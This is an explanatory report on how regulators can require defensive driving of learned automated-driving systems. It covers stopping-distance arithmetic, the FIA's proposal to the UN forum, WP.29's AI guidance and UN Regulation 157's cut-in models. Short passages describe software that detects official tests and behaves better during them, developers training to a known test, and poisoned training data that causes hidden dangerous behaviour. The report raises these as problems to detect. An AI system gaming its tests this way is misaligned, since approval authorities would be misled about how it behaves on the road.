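# Requiring defensive driving of AI drivers: safety, security and environmental performance as limits on learned behaviour

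## What it means to require defensive driving of a learned system

Defensive driving means keeping enough margin to avoid harm even when other people make mistakes or conditions are bad. Driving schools and employers teach it to human drivers, and regulators now have to work out whether they can require it of two kinds of system. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. A driver assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. Engineers increasingly let both kinds learn to drive from data instead of writing the rules by hand. An inspector can read a hand-written rule, but before anyone can check a learned system, someone has to define defensive driving in numbers, decide how strictly the requirement binds, and specify what evidence would show that a car had failed it.

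### Defensive driving and the parked van

The *Reference Guide for NSC DDC Instructor-led Training* (2024), a manual for driving instructors from the US non-profit National Safety Council, defines defensive driving as driving to save "lives, time and money", whatever the conditions and whatever other people do, so bad weather and other people's unsafe driving don't excuse a collision. The guide also defines a preventable collision as one in which "the driver failed to do everything reasonable to avoid it". The Council chose "reasonable" over "possible" because the possibilities are endless, whereas people can measure and learn reasonable actions. The same choice comes up with software, since a car that did everything possible to avoid hitting anyone would never drive.

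A driver can also obey the law without driving defensively. The Council gives the example of someone driving at a legal 60 mph in poor visibility while most of the traffic is doing 45. The Government of Ontario's *Safe and Responsible Driving* handbook warns drivers that they may be responsible for a collision even when someone else did wrong, if they could have done something to avoid it.

Now take a car travelling at 30 mph along a residential street. A van stands parked at the kerb, and a child could be standing in front of it, out of the driver's sight. Nobody is visible. *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a chapter of the UK's Highway Code, tells drivers to pass parked vehicles slowly, ice cream vans above all, since children may run out. NZTA's *Extend your vision*, which is New Zealand's official advice, adds a cushion of space at the side. The National Safety Council's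 stopping distances, which assume a competent driver, good tyres and dry concrete, put numbers on the benefit of slowing down:

| Speed (mph) | Distance before braking starts (ft) | Braking distance (ft) | Total (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 5 | 42 |
| 20 | 73 | 19 | 92 |
| 30 | 110 | 43 | 153 |
| 40 | 147 | 76 | 223 |

Suppose a child steps out 100 feet ahead of a car. The outcome depends on the speed the driver chose earlier, while the street still looked empty. At 20 mph, the car stops 8 feet short of the child. At 30 mph, it travels 110 feet before the brakes come on, so it reaches the child at full speed.

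The table uses the formula d = vt + v²/(2μg), where d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the delay before braking, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. The Council uses 2.5 seconds for t and 0.7 for μ. The 2.5 seconds is meant for human drivers, and software may need less time or more. If the child appears only 40 feet ahead, a human driver must be travelling at just under 10 mph to stop in time. A system that starts braking within half a second (an assumed figure) could do about 22 mph and still stop. So a speed limit copied from advice to humans could be needlessly low for one system and too high for another that takes a long time to recognise a child partly hidden by a van. A rule about the margin, meaning the distance available minus the distance needed to stop, would suit both systems better.

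Road-safety bodies recommend different following distances even for human drivers. The National Safety Council recommends staying at least three seconds behind the vehicle in front, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard, 0.75 to react and 0.5 as a cushion. It adds another second for each poor driving condition. Safe Driving for Life's *Defensive driving*, a page of advice for British drivers, recommends two seconds in good, dry conditions. At 60 mph, the one-second difference is 88 feet. If a regulator requires "defensive" driving without specifying a following distance, somebody else has to choose it.

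### How a system learns to drive

A learned policy is a function that turns what the vehicle senses into driving actions. For example, it might take in camera images and the car's current speed, and output a steering angle and an amount of braking. The function is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training consists of adjusting these weights, either to fit data or by trial and error.

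In imitation learning, developers record human drivers and adjust the network's weights until its action in each recorded scene is close to the human's. The policy's behaviour at the van therefore depends heavily on how people drove past vans in the recordings. If most of them passed at 30 mph and no child appeared, 30 mph counts as the correct speed. A few recordings in which slowing down prevented a collision have little effect on training when there are thousands in which it made no visible difference.

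In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error. It drives, typically in a simulator, a scoring rule rates the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. What the policy learns about vans depends on the scoring rule and on how often a child enters the road in the simulator.

Both methods need an objective, a quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. In imitation, this is the difference between the system's driving and the human driver's. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, gives "maximise time savings" and "minimize collision risk" as examples of objectives. A constraint is a limit that the system must respect however much breaking it would improve the objective.

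In an invented example, the score falls by 1 point for every second of delay and by 10,000 points for hitting a child. Slowing for the van adds 4 seconds, and on one pass in 10,000 a child steps out whom only a slower car would miss. Slowing therefore loses 4 points on every pass and saves an average of 1, so the best-scoring policy drives straight past. With a penalty above 40,000 points, the best-scoring policy slows down, but it still weighs the child's safety against the delay, and a long enough delay or a low enough chance of a child stepping out would make it drive straight past again. Under a constraint on the margin, the 4-second delay would not affect whether the car slowed. Mathematical methods exist for training a policy under a limit, but a policy that kept to the limit in training may still break it on the road.

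Neither method produces a line of code about vans. A hand-written rule might keep the speed below 15 mph whenever a parked vehicle blocks the view of the kerb. An inspector could find that rule and question the 15 mph limit. The code of a learned policy describes how to multiply and add the weights, and it would be the same whether or not the policy slows at the van. The difference is in the values of the weights, and no single weight represents vans or children. The International Transport Forum says more generally that even an expert who understands the code, or the system's designer, may be unable to explain a particular decision. It adds that learned systems may respond differently to identical sensor inputs, so one good pass on a test track proves little.

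Developers can use hand-written rules alongside a learned policy, and the Forum still sees a use for them where the car must follow a rule every time. An inspector can then once again read what the car is supposed to do, at least in the situations the rules cover.

### Safe, secure and environmentally sound

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, has proposed to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum that automated driving should always tend toward safe, secure and environmentally sound outcomes. No one can test a system against this requirement until each of the three qualities is defined as something measurable.

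Safe driving keeps people inside and outside the vehicle from harm. The obvious measure is the number of collisions that injure someone per million miles driven. Because such collisions are rare, the margin at the van is useful as an early sign.

Security, as distinct from safety, concerns deliberate interference, such as a forged satellite signal or a road sign altered to fool a camera. The International Transport Forum describes cybersecurity robustness as a system's ability to perform its intended functions even under attack. A tester could measure it as the share of attacks, from a fixed list, during which the car keeps driving correctly or stops safely. The list will always be incomplete because attackers invent new methods.

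Environmentally sound driving can be measured by energy used per mile on a stated route or, for a car that burns fuel, by carbon dioxide emitted per mile. *What's defensive driving?*, from the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, promises organisations that a defensive driving course will cut their fuel consumption, but gives no figure. This is plausible, since a driver who looks far ahead brakes less. At the van, however, safety and saving energy conflict slightly. A 1,500 kg car that slows from 30 to 20 mph gives up about 0.02 kWh of kinetic energy, and an electric car recovers only part of it. That is a tiny amount, but if the training objective counted energy and no child ever appeared in training, it would still favour keeping up speed.

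Somebody therefore has to rank the outcomes. The International Transport Forum puts safety ahead of every other benefit of automated vehicles and quotes Germany's transport ministry making the same point. One way to apply that ranking is to make safety a constraint and energy saving an objective, so that the car saves as much energy as it can while keeping the required safety margin.

### A limit, a rate or a tendency

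"Always tends toward" could mean at least three different things, and a developer could meet one of them while failing another.

A regulator might mean a **hard limit**, which the car must never break. Passing the van, the car would never travel too fast to stop for a child. One reliable recording of a breach would refute the claim that a system complies, but a million passes without a breach wouldn't prove it, since the next van may be parked on a bend in the rain. A mathematical proof could cover cases nobody has driven, but only under assumptions about sensors, brakes and other people. Without any assumptions about the child, the limit would bring the car to a halt beside every parked van, because the distance to where she might appear shrinks to nothing as the car draws level with the front of the van, and the permitted speed falls to zero with it. A usable limit has to assume, for instance,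 that she moves no faster than a run and needs a moment to get from behind the van into the car's path. Someone has to put a number on such assumptions, which involve the same judgement as the National Safety Council's "reasonable".

The regulator might instead set a **limit on frequency**, under which the car may fall short of the required margin on no more than one pass in 10,000. A single breach would then not prove that the car exceeds the limit. Five breaches in 10,000 passes would be strong evidence that it does, because a car that kept to the limit would produce that many in only about one in 270 such trials.

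Rarer events take far more driving to measure. The International Transport Forum cites a US figure of one death per 74 million miles of human driving. To show with 95% confidence that a system does no worse, a fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, some 222 million miles, without a death. This calculation assumes that crashes are independent, but the Forum warns that a software update can cause a cluster of crashes with a common cause. The fleet's record before the update would not reveal that risk. An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Total deaths could fall while most of the remaining victims were children, an outcome the Forum expects the public to resist.

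The last possibility is a **tendency**, a pattern that shows only over many trips. For example, the car slows down more when it can see less, and its margins don't shrink from one software version to the next. To refute a claimed tendency, an investigator would compare many passes on similar streets at similar times of day. If the fleet passes vans at the same speed as it passes an empty kerb, it lacks the tendency. If average margins fall after an update, the tendency has weakened. No single pass can show whether the tendency exists, so a developer can dismiss any bad pass as an exception unless the rule specifies the quantity, the comparison and the period.

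Dropping the tendency and keeping only the limits would still be a mistake. A car that drove every mile with exactly the smallest margin allowed would break no hard limit and no limit on frequency, but few driving instructors would call it defensive.

### Who checks, and what they check

The kind of evidence a regulator can use depends on when it examines the vehicle. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. Countries in a 1958 UN agreement recognise approvals that other members have granted, according to an EU decision on EUR-Lex. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules and the authority acts afterwards. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, does not certify vehicles. NHTSA (2020) explains in a notice on its test procedures that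 the manufacturer must certify compliance and that the official test procedures are for the agency's own checks. The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2010) chapter prohibits the sale of vehicles that don't comply and provides for notification when defects are found.

Type approval suits a hard limit fairly well. The authority can park a van on a test track, send out a dummy child and see whether the car stops. But a developer who knows the test can train for that van and dummy, which is why the International Transport Forum wants authorities to keep updating and randomising their scenarios. Measuring frequencies and tendencies takes far more driving than any test track can supply, so the evidence arrives mostly after sale, under either system. By then the software may have changed, and the Forum points out that a certificate can end up describing a system that no longer exists.

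Rules also differ in what they regulate:

- A rule on **outcomes** fixes the result, such as a maximum rate of injury, and leaves the means to the developer. It fits learned systems well, because nobody needs to understand the weights to count injuries. The drawback is that for rare harms the count comes late, and people have to be hurt first.
- A rule on **design** prescribes what the vehicle contains, for example a separate module that caps speed beside parked vehicles. An inspector can verify that the module is there before the first sale. For the learned part itself, a rule on the type of network or the number of cameras would say very little about what happens at the van.
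- A rule on the developer's **process** prescribes how the company works: that it lists hidden pedestrians as a hazard, tests for them, keeps records and corrects what goes wrong. An auditor can check all this in advance. A careful company can still produce a car that passes the van too fast.

Regulators combine duties on outcomes with duties on process. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN forum that adopts vehicle regulations, did this in the rules for driverless systems it adopted in June 2026. The systems must pose no unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the van, the safety case would have to include the child's assumed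 speed.

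## The FIA's proposal to the UN vehicle-regulation forum

The FIA represents motorists rather than manufacturers. Its more than 240 member organisations, including Germany's ADAC and Britain's AA, together represent over 80 million road users (FIA, 2025). In January 2023 the FIA's expert presented a paper on AI (GRVA-15-04) to GRVA, the working party that prepares rules on automated and connected vehicles for WP.29. GRVA's minutes, in the catalogue entry for FIA Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations* (2023), list only the topics he covered: the role of the driver, transparency when an authority approves a system containing AI, and what GRVA should take on. The FIA's demands appear in FIA Region I's *Will AI Controlled Automated Vehicles Be Safe for Road Users?* (2023), a set of slides that its branch for Europe, the Middle East and Africa prepared for a UN event that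 March.

### The argument before the FIA's paper

GRVA had been arguing for two years about whether anyone could test AI. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) treated AI as software, and therefore as a design feature for which regulators should write no design requirements. Russia's expert told GRVA that verifying an AI system's performance was impossible, and suggested leaving any reduction of risk to an audit. The expert from CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, disputed that verification was impossible and pointed to statistical methods and to black-box testing, in which a tester feeds a system inputs and judges the outputs without looking inside.

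The secretariat then collected the delegations' positions in document GRVA-11-03 and drafted guidance from them. The minutes of the 2021 debate, in *Artificial Intelligence* by UNECE (the UN commission that hosts WP.29), show how unsettled the subject was. The American expert asked what the exercise was for. The British expert pointed out that AI could also affect emissions. The FIA's expert said that most AI interacts with people and asked how GRVA should take them into account. GRVA invited him to provide something on this, and his 2023 paper built on GRVA-11-03 and on talks with industry.

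### What the FIA asked for

Each demand is a line or two on the slides, so the wording leaves much unspecified. FIA Region I proposed no measurements. The right-hand column of the table lists possible ones.

| Demand | Kind of requirement | What an inspector could measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI must follow "ethical and defensive approaches" | Tendency | Whether speed past parked vans falls as the view gets worse, over many passes |
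| AI must not harm people; it must always act to avoid damage or, failing that, minimise it | Hard limit, as worded | Collisions, and the impact speed compared with the lowest that braking could have achieved |
| AI must treat all persons in the same ethically correct way | Limit on frequency | How often the car detects people late, compared across groups |
| No self-learning functions in operation | Rule on design | Whether the weights still match the approved ones |
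| Testers can check for valid AI software throughout the vehicle's life | Rule on design | A version number or digital fingerprint at each inspection |
| Testers can detect illegal "cycle beating", meaning software that behaves better during official tests, as Volkswagen's did | Limit on behaviour, with a duty to make it checkable | The gap between results in the official test and on the road |
| The driver can reset whatever the AI has learned from the driver | Rule on design | Driving after a reset, compared with a new car's |
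| The driver can agree to updates unrelated to safety, security or environmental performance | Rule on process | Update and consent records |

A car could meet a requirement to minimise damage and still fail a requirement to drive defensively. Suppose the child behind the van steps out 40 feet ahead of a car doing 30 mph, on the same dry road as before. If the software starts braking after half a second, the car covers 22 feet before the brakes come on and hits her at about 23 mph. The car could not have braked any better after she appeared, so an inspector who judges it only from that moment would find that it minimised the damage. A car doing 20 mph would have stopped about 6 feet short of her. To fault the faster car, the inspector needs a requirement that covers its speed while the street still looked empty. The word "defensive" supplies one, but it appears in only one line of FIA Region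 I's closing summary and is not defined.

If "always act in such a way as to avoid" is read to cover the approach to the van as well, the car would have to stop beside every parked van, because the clause has no qualifier like the National Safety Council's "reasonable". The clause also doesn't define damage. A car that brakes hard enough to avoid injuring a cyclist may injure its own passenger, and an inspector would need a way to compare the two injuries.

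Equal treatment also needs some interpretation. The FIA presumably means equal protection rather than identical driving around everyone, since the Highway Code tells drivers to take extra care around children. A system that recognises adults at 60 metres but small children only at 40 would then have to go slower where children might be. Testers can measure this on a track, provided somebody decides which groups to compare and how large a difference counts as a failure.

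The ban on self-learning has the clearest test, and it ensures that the software on the road is the software that was certified. But a car can't learn from its own near miss at the van until the manufacturer has collected the data, retrained the policy and sent out an update. A car's driving can also change while its weights stay fixed. When GRVA returned to AI in May 2023, the expert from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, favoured considering a general ban on learning in use, but warned that new map data could also make a system perform worse.

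In its slides, FIA Region I would allow the AI to learn from the driver, provided the driver can reset it. This fits with the ban only if "learn" means something narrower, such as copying the owner's preferred following distance. Even this could undo defensive driving. An owner who habitually follows one second behind the vehicle ahead would teach the car to do the same, and would have little reason to reset it if they like that distance. The authority would need to set a minimum following distance that the owner's preference could not override.

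### Black-box testing and certification

FIA Region I argues that consumers cannot judge an opaque AI system, so an independent authority should certify each type of vehicle, test it on real roads before approval and during production, and impose requirements to reduce the risks. It calls the black-box approach "a critical methodology for safety" and wants simulations and audits alongside it.

The FIA, a consumers' federation, wants its requirements to be neutral between technologies, and the same black-box test works on both learned and hand-written software. CLEPA, which represents suppliers, had already defended black-box testing against Russia, so the two groups agreed on the method.

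A black-box test still covers only a sample of streets, and software that recognises the test can pass it and then drive differently elsewhere. The FIA evidently had such software in mind when it asked for cycle beating to be detectable. Testing on real roads helps because it gives the software fewer signs that it is being tested. The audits also help because an auditor can examine the training data and the developer's own test results, which are not part of a pure black-box test.

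A test also needs a pass mark. An inspector can measure the car's speed past the van precisely, but has no grounds to fail the car unless someone has set a maximum speed for the view available. The slides contain no such limit and no method for setting one.

### The industry's reply

CLEPA, which represents suppliers, and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, responded in May 2023 with *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (GRVA-16-04). OICA's expert told GRVA that WP.29's existing regulations were still effective for AI and machine learning "as currently used in vehicles".

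The reasoning is easiest to follow in *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, an undated slide deck by Serafino Abate of Volvo Cars, who was working with OICA. It describes how software written by a machine-learning algorithm is approved. The manufacturer tests the software in house against the applicable regulations. A technical service, a test organisation working for the approval authority, tests it again, and the authority grants type approval. Any later change goes through the manufacturer's system for managing updates, which UN rules already require. It doesn't matter at any stage whether a person or an algorithm wrote the software, because a braking test, for example, measures how the car brakes.

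This is a sound argument about which rules apply, but Abate claims only that such tests address "(some of the) risks for harm", and several delegations doubted that they went far enough. The British expert said that testing systems developed with machine learning posed a particular challenge for regulators. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, but said that tests of this technology may not be repeatable. Japan was concerned about what happens after deployment, and the European Commission saw a role for in-service monitoring, which means collecting and reporting data on how vehicles behave on the road. OICA's own expert said "poisoned data" was a major issue still to be addressed. Corrupted training data can teach a policy dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare scenes, which a standard braking test is unlikely to include.

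Britain made a stronger objection eighteen months later, in the debate on the UK Department for Transport's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024). Its representative listed six UN regulations that require a functional safety assessment, a check on how a system guards against its own failures. WP.29 had no framework for that assessment when AI was part of a safety-critical system. A regulation can therefore legally cover a learned braking system even though the assessor has no agreed way to judge it. That is a serious gap in the industry's case, but closing it wouldn't by itself produce defensive driving. The assessor would learn how to examine the car's software, but the margin at the van would count only if a rule required it.

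### What WP.29 adopted in 2024

OICA presented a draft resolution with guidance on AI in the same week as its position paper. Germany's expert asked whether recommendations alone would be too weak, and Britain's wanted provisions on training data. The FIA, on the consumer side, supported the industry's text when it came back in September 2023, and the amended version became CLEPA, OICA, and FIA Foundation's *Proposal amendment to the draft resolution with guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

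The document lost status as it moved through the forum. UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that in January 2024 GRVA changed "resolution" to "guidance document" in the title to reflect how mature the text was. In March, Canada and the European Commission saw value in the document but thought WP.29 need not endorse it yet. OICA argued for endorsement. WP.29 adopted the document in June 2024 as UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), numbered WP.29/1182.

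According to its official summary, WP.29/1182 defines AI-based systems, surveys their uses and makes four recommendations:

- Developers should implement AI algorithms "considering safety, security, environmental performance and societal impacts".
- Software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes.
- Developers should validate AI systems, and have them assessed, before deployment.
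- Everyone involved should respect data protection rules.

The summary doesn't include defensive driving, or the duty to avoid harm and otherwise minimise it. It does group safety, security and environmental performance together, as FIA Region I's slides had, but the slides used the three terms only to identify the updates that a driver could not refuse. The session reports don't show who added the phrase to the UN text, and it may well have come from elsewhere. The recommendation on updates partly matches the FIA's preference for frozen software, as it would allow learning between versions but require significant changes to go back to the authority.

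The word "considering" matters most for the defensive-driving demand. A developer could weigh the child behind the van, record the discussion, decide that 30 mph was acceptable and comply fully. This is a non-binding rule on process, and an auditor could check compliance from the record. The FIA had asked for a rule on the car's behaviour, requiring it always to act to avoid harm.

### The working group and its drafts

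WP.29 set up an informal working group on AI in March 2025, after Britain and Germany proposed it. According to UNECE's *AI* (2025), it did so because manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, and approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how the companies had developed them. The two countries wanted a guide to best practice. The United States had earlier called a full regulatory framework premature, and OICA did not want the group to develop new requirements on top of existing general laws on AI.

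A year later, WP.29 revised the group's task. The group would produce a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers instead of the best-practice guide, according to UNECE's *AI informal group* (2026). Sweden's representative supported the change but said somebody would eventually have to clarify how approval authorities should assess AI.

The group's draft of April 2026, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers AI that perceives the road, plans the car's path and controls its motion, including end-to-end systems in which one learned network does all three. It sorts the risks by stage of development and use, from specification to monitoring on the road. It also says current regulations may need evaluation to deal with AI-specific testing and updating, a more cautious position than the industry took in 2023. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues WP.29's documents, lists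 a companion catalogue of 23 risks, including "blackbox behaviour", against 14 in a version from OICA and CLEPA. The FIA wanted authorities to test systems despite their opacity, whereas the catalogue treats opacity as a hazard for the manufacturer to manage.

Most of these risks are ways development can go wrong, such as too few tests or a world that changes after training. A manufacturer could manage all 23 and still sell a car that passes the van at 30 mph, if its engineers had specified that speed. The main technical standard on the subject, ISO/PAS 8800, has the same gap. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives the standard's scope as the risk of "undesired safety-related behaviour", so someone else must first decide what behaviour is desired.

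When the group met in London in June 2026, Germany and Japan proposed adding recommended requirements, including test criteria with thresholds and checks throughout the vehicle's life. This was the closest any proposal had come to a pass mark, but it covered how to set thresholds and set none for defensive driving. CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies, asked for standardised access to software versions, event logs and sensor calibration. Lifetime checks would then cover much more than the FIA's question of whether the right software is installed, since a car with approved software can still miss a child if its camera is misaligned. OICA and CLEPA wanted to remove the separate paragraph on systematic performance disparities, which most closely matched the FIA's demand for equal treatment, and rely on the paragraph before it. The United States marked parts of the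 draft as outside the group's remit. All these positions appear in GlobalAutoRegs' record of the meeting.

The group cut the draft back to driving functions and sent it unfinished to WP.29, which gave it another year. In July the chairs backed a reorganisation to deal with "structural shortcomings", in the words of the minutes, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to move the table of practices for managing each risk into an annex. By September the group had a refreshed draft and planned to submit a formal document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafting instructions in GlobalAutoRegs' list of recent papers are to keep the language on risk management conceptual and to avoid prescriptive guidance. A minimum margin beside a parked van would be prescriptive, so the reference document is unlikely to include one. WP.29 put its binding requirements for automated driving into the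 separate rules of June 2026.

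## UN Regulation No. 157: a model driver decides which collisions are avoidable

WP.29 had quantified careful driving in a binding rule well before 2026. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver and hand control back when they reach their limits. It is a type-approval rule, in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. The figures below come from the version that took effect in January 2023, which allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

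These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic, so the case of the parked van and the child rarely arises. The comparable hazard on a motorway is the cut-in, in which a slower car in the next lane moves into the gap ahead. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and where the regulation gives no specific figure, it must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Test engineers also need to know how late a cut-in must be for the resulting collision not to count against the system, and the regulation provides a formula and two simulated drivers to determine this.

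### Distances the system has to keep

Up to 60 km/h, the minimum following distance is the vehicle's speed multiplied by a time gap, which grows with speed:

| Speed (km/h) | Cars and light vans: gap (s) | Distance (m) | Buses and larger goods vehicles: gap (s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

Above 60 km/h, the system follows the rules of the country it is driving in. At 60 km/h, the legal minimum gap for a car is 26.7 metres, which is shorter than both the two-second gap that British drivers learn (33 metres) and the National Safety Council's three seconds (50 metres). Software that reacts within about one second can still avoid a collision at that gap, even if the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the system at only 6 m/s².

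Two other limits come closer to what a driving instructor would recognise. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or person in its lane, so it may drive only at speeds that let it stop within the distance its sensors cover. Before a routine lane change, it must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the very edge of its rear sensor range, even if it detects none. The assumed speed is 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The system may change lanes only if that vehicle could stay at least one second behind without braking harder than 3 m/s². For a car doing 100 km/h where the limit is 130, the rear sensors must therefore detect about 81 metres of clear road. A limit for the parked van would rest on the same kind of assumption.

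### When a cut-in collision counts as avoidable

The regulation requires the system to avoid a collision with a car cutting in if three conditions hold. The other car is slower and keeps its speed constant. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. And the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is long enough when the outer edge of its front tyre is 30 cm past the lane marking:

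time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the system brakes at 6 m/s² to match the other car's speed, divided by the closing speed. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the 0.35 seconds covers perceiving the danger and building up braking force. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

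At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The car covers 3.5 metres of that gap before the brakes take hold and 8.3 metres while braking. At 20 m/s, the threshold rises to 2.02 seconds, or 40 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed.

If the other car leaves only 11 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a collision no longer breaches this clause. The system must still try to reduce the harm, and it must not switch itself off or "unreasonably" change its control strategy because a crash is coming.

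### The model driver, step by step

The formula covers only cut-ins. For the rest, an annex to the regulation describes a simulated driver, developed by Japanese experts, and applies it to three situations: a cut-in, a cut-out (the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle) and sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. Approval authorities may take the model as guidance, whereas the cut-in formula is binding. In a cut-in the model driver goes through these steps:

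1. The driver ignores a neighbouring car that wanders up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because drivers do that all the time.
2. When the car goes further than that, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes come on.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road.

The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Suppose the neighbouring car leaves its normal path 22 metres ahead and the closing speed is 10 m/s. The regulation's parameters then give this sequence:

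| Time (s) | What the model driver does | Gap left (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sees the car leave its normal path | 22.0 |
| 0.40 | Recognises a cut-in | 18.0 |
| 1.15 | Starts to brake | 10.5 |
| 1.75 | Reaches full braking | 5.0 |
| 2.77 | Matches the other car's speed | 1.0 |

With a starting gap of 20 metres, the same driver would hit the other car at a closing speed of about 4 m/s, and an authority using the model would class the collision as unpreventable. Each extra tenth of a second of assumed reaction time adds a metre to the gap the driver needs to avoid a collision. The regulation states that automated systems may avoid some collisions that the model driver can't.

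The model driver also keeps a longer gap than the system has to. In the sudden-braking scenario, the annex places the model driver two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is 33 metres at 60 km/h. If that vehicle immediately brakes at 1 g, the model driver needs a gap of about 28 metres to avoid hitting it, and so would crash at the system's legal minimum of 26.7 metres. The shorter gap is acceptable only because the regulation separately requires the system to avoid this collision, which it can do by reacting faster than a person.

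The model driver never slows down in advance. When a car in the next lane is catching up with a slow lorry, a defensive driver expects the car to pull out and makes room. The model driver holds a steady speed until the car has left its normal path and a crash is less than two seconds away, then brakes as hard as possible.

### A second model that slows down earlier

Mattas and colleagues proposed a simulated driver called the fuzzy safety model, and WP.29 added it to the regulation as a second option. Fuzzy logic replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a number between 0 and 1. If a gap is rated 0.5 unsafe, for example, the simulated driver brakes gently.

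The model first checks whether the neighbouring car is ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the system's own lane. It then compares the time the car needs to close the sideways gap with the time the automated vehicle needs to get completely past it. If the automated vehicle would be clear at least 0.1 seconds before the two paths met, it can carry on. Otherwise the model computes two scores for the gap ahead:

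- The **proactive score** asks what would happen if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 if the automated vehicle could stop comfortably, at 4 m/s², and 1 if even 6 m/s² would only just be enough. Both cases allow 0.75 seconds to react and a small safety distance.
- The **critical score** asks the same about the present closing speed, with the other car holding its speed. It is 0 if comfortable braking would do and 1 if the vehicle would need the full 6 m/s².

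While the critical score is 0, the model brakes at 4 m/s² times the proactive score. When the critical score is above 0, it brakes at 4 m/s² plus 2 m/s² times the critical score. The next table applies these rules to a vehicle travelling at a steady 60 km/h while a car doing 24 km/h drifts towards the vehicle's lane, so the closing speed is again 10 m/s.

| Gap (m) | Proactive score | Critical score | Braking (m/s²) |
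|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 0.52 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.48 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

The first model driver would do nothing at 41 metres or at 30, because the crash is still at least three seconds away. The fuzzy driver has already begun to slow down, before the situation becomes an emergency. The Centre's abstract for *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* likewise describes defensive drivers as slowing comfortably in anticipation so that they don't end up in an emergency.

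The fuzzy driver is still less defensive than a good human. It responds to a car that is already moving sideways, but can't predict that move from the slow lorry ahead of the car. The regulation also uses the model only to sort collisions into preventable and unpreventable. A manufacturer doesn't have to make its vehicle drive like the model, and a system that brakes late and hard passes if it avoids the collisions the model would avoid.

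### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

Mattas and colleagues compared four models: the regulation's cut-in formula, turned into a simulated driver; the first model driver; the fuzzy model; and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a minimum-distance rule from the driving-technology company Mobileye. They began with a grid of artificial cut-ins, varying the gap, the two vehicles' speeds and how quickly the other car moved across. The formula and the first model driver failed to avoid collisions in similar cases. The fuzzy model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety avoided many of those collisions, especially when a distant car moved over slowly and left plenty of time to react.

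The team then tested the models on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways near Cologne. They picked the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to five seconds or less, and simulated each one with each model in place of the driver behind. The real drivers had avoided a crash in all 99, so any simulated collision meant that the model had wrongly classed the case as unpreventable. Because a model could score perfectly on this test by braking whenever another car was near, the team also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in adjacent lanes where nobody changed lane, and counted how often each model braked unnecessarily.

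| Model | Collisions in 99 real cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's cut-in formula | 14 | 0 |
| First model driver | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cases where the formula or the first model driver failed, the real drivers braked early and never harder than 3 m/s². An authority that relied on either model could therefore approve a system that crashes where an ordinary driver would have avoided the collision by slowing down a little.

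The fuzzy model's caution made it brake needlessly in 6.5% of the pairs. Mattas and colleagues point out that it braked mildly, with a spread of braking strengths close to that of real drivers, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety braked less often but much harder. Milder but more frequent braking seems a reasonable compromise on a motorway, where a sudden stop endangers the vehicle behind, although every needless slowdown wastes some time and energy.

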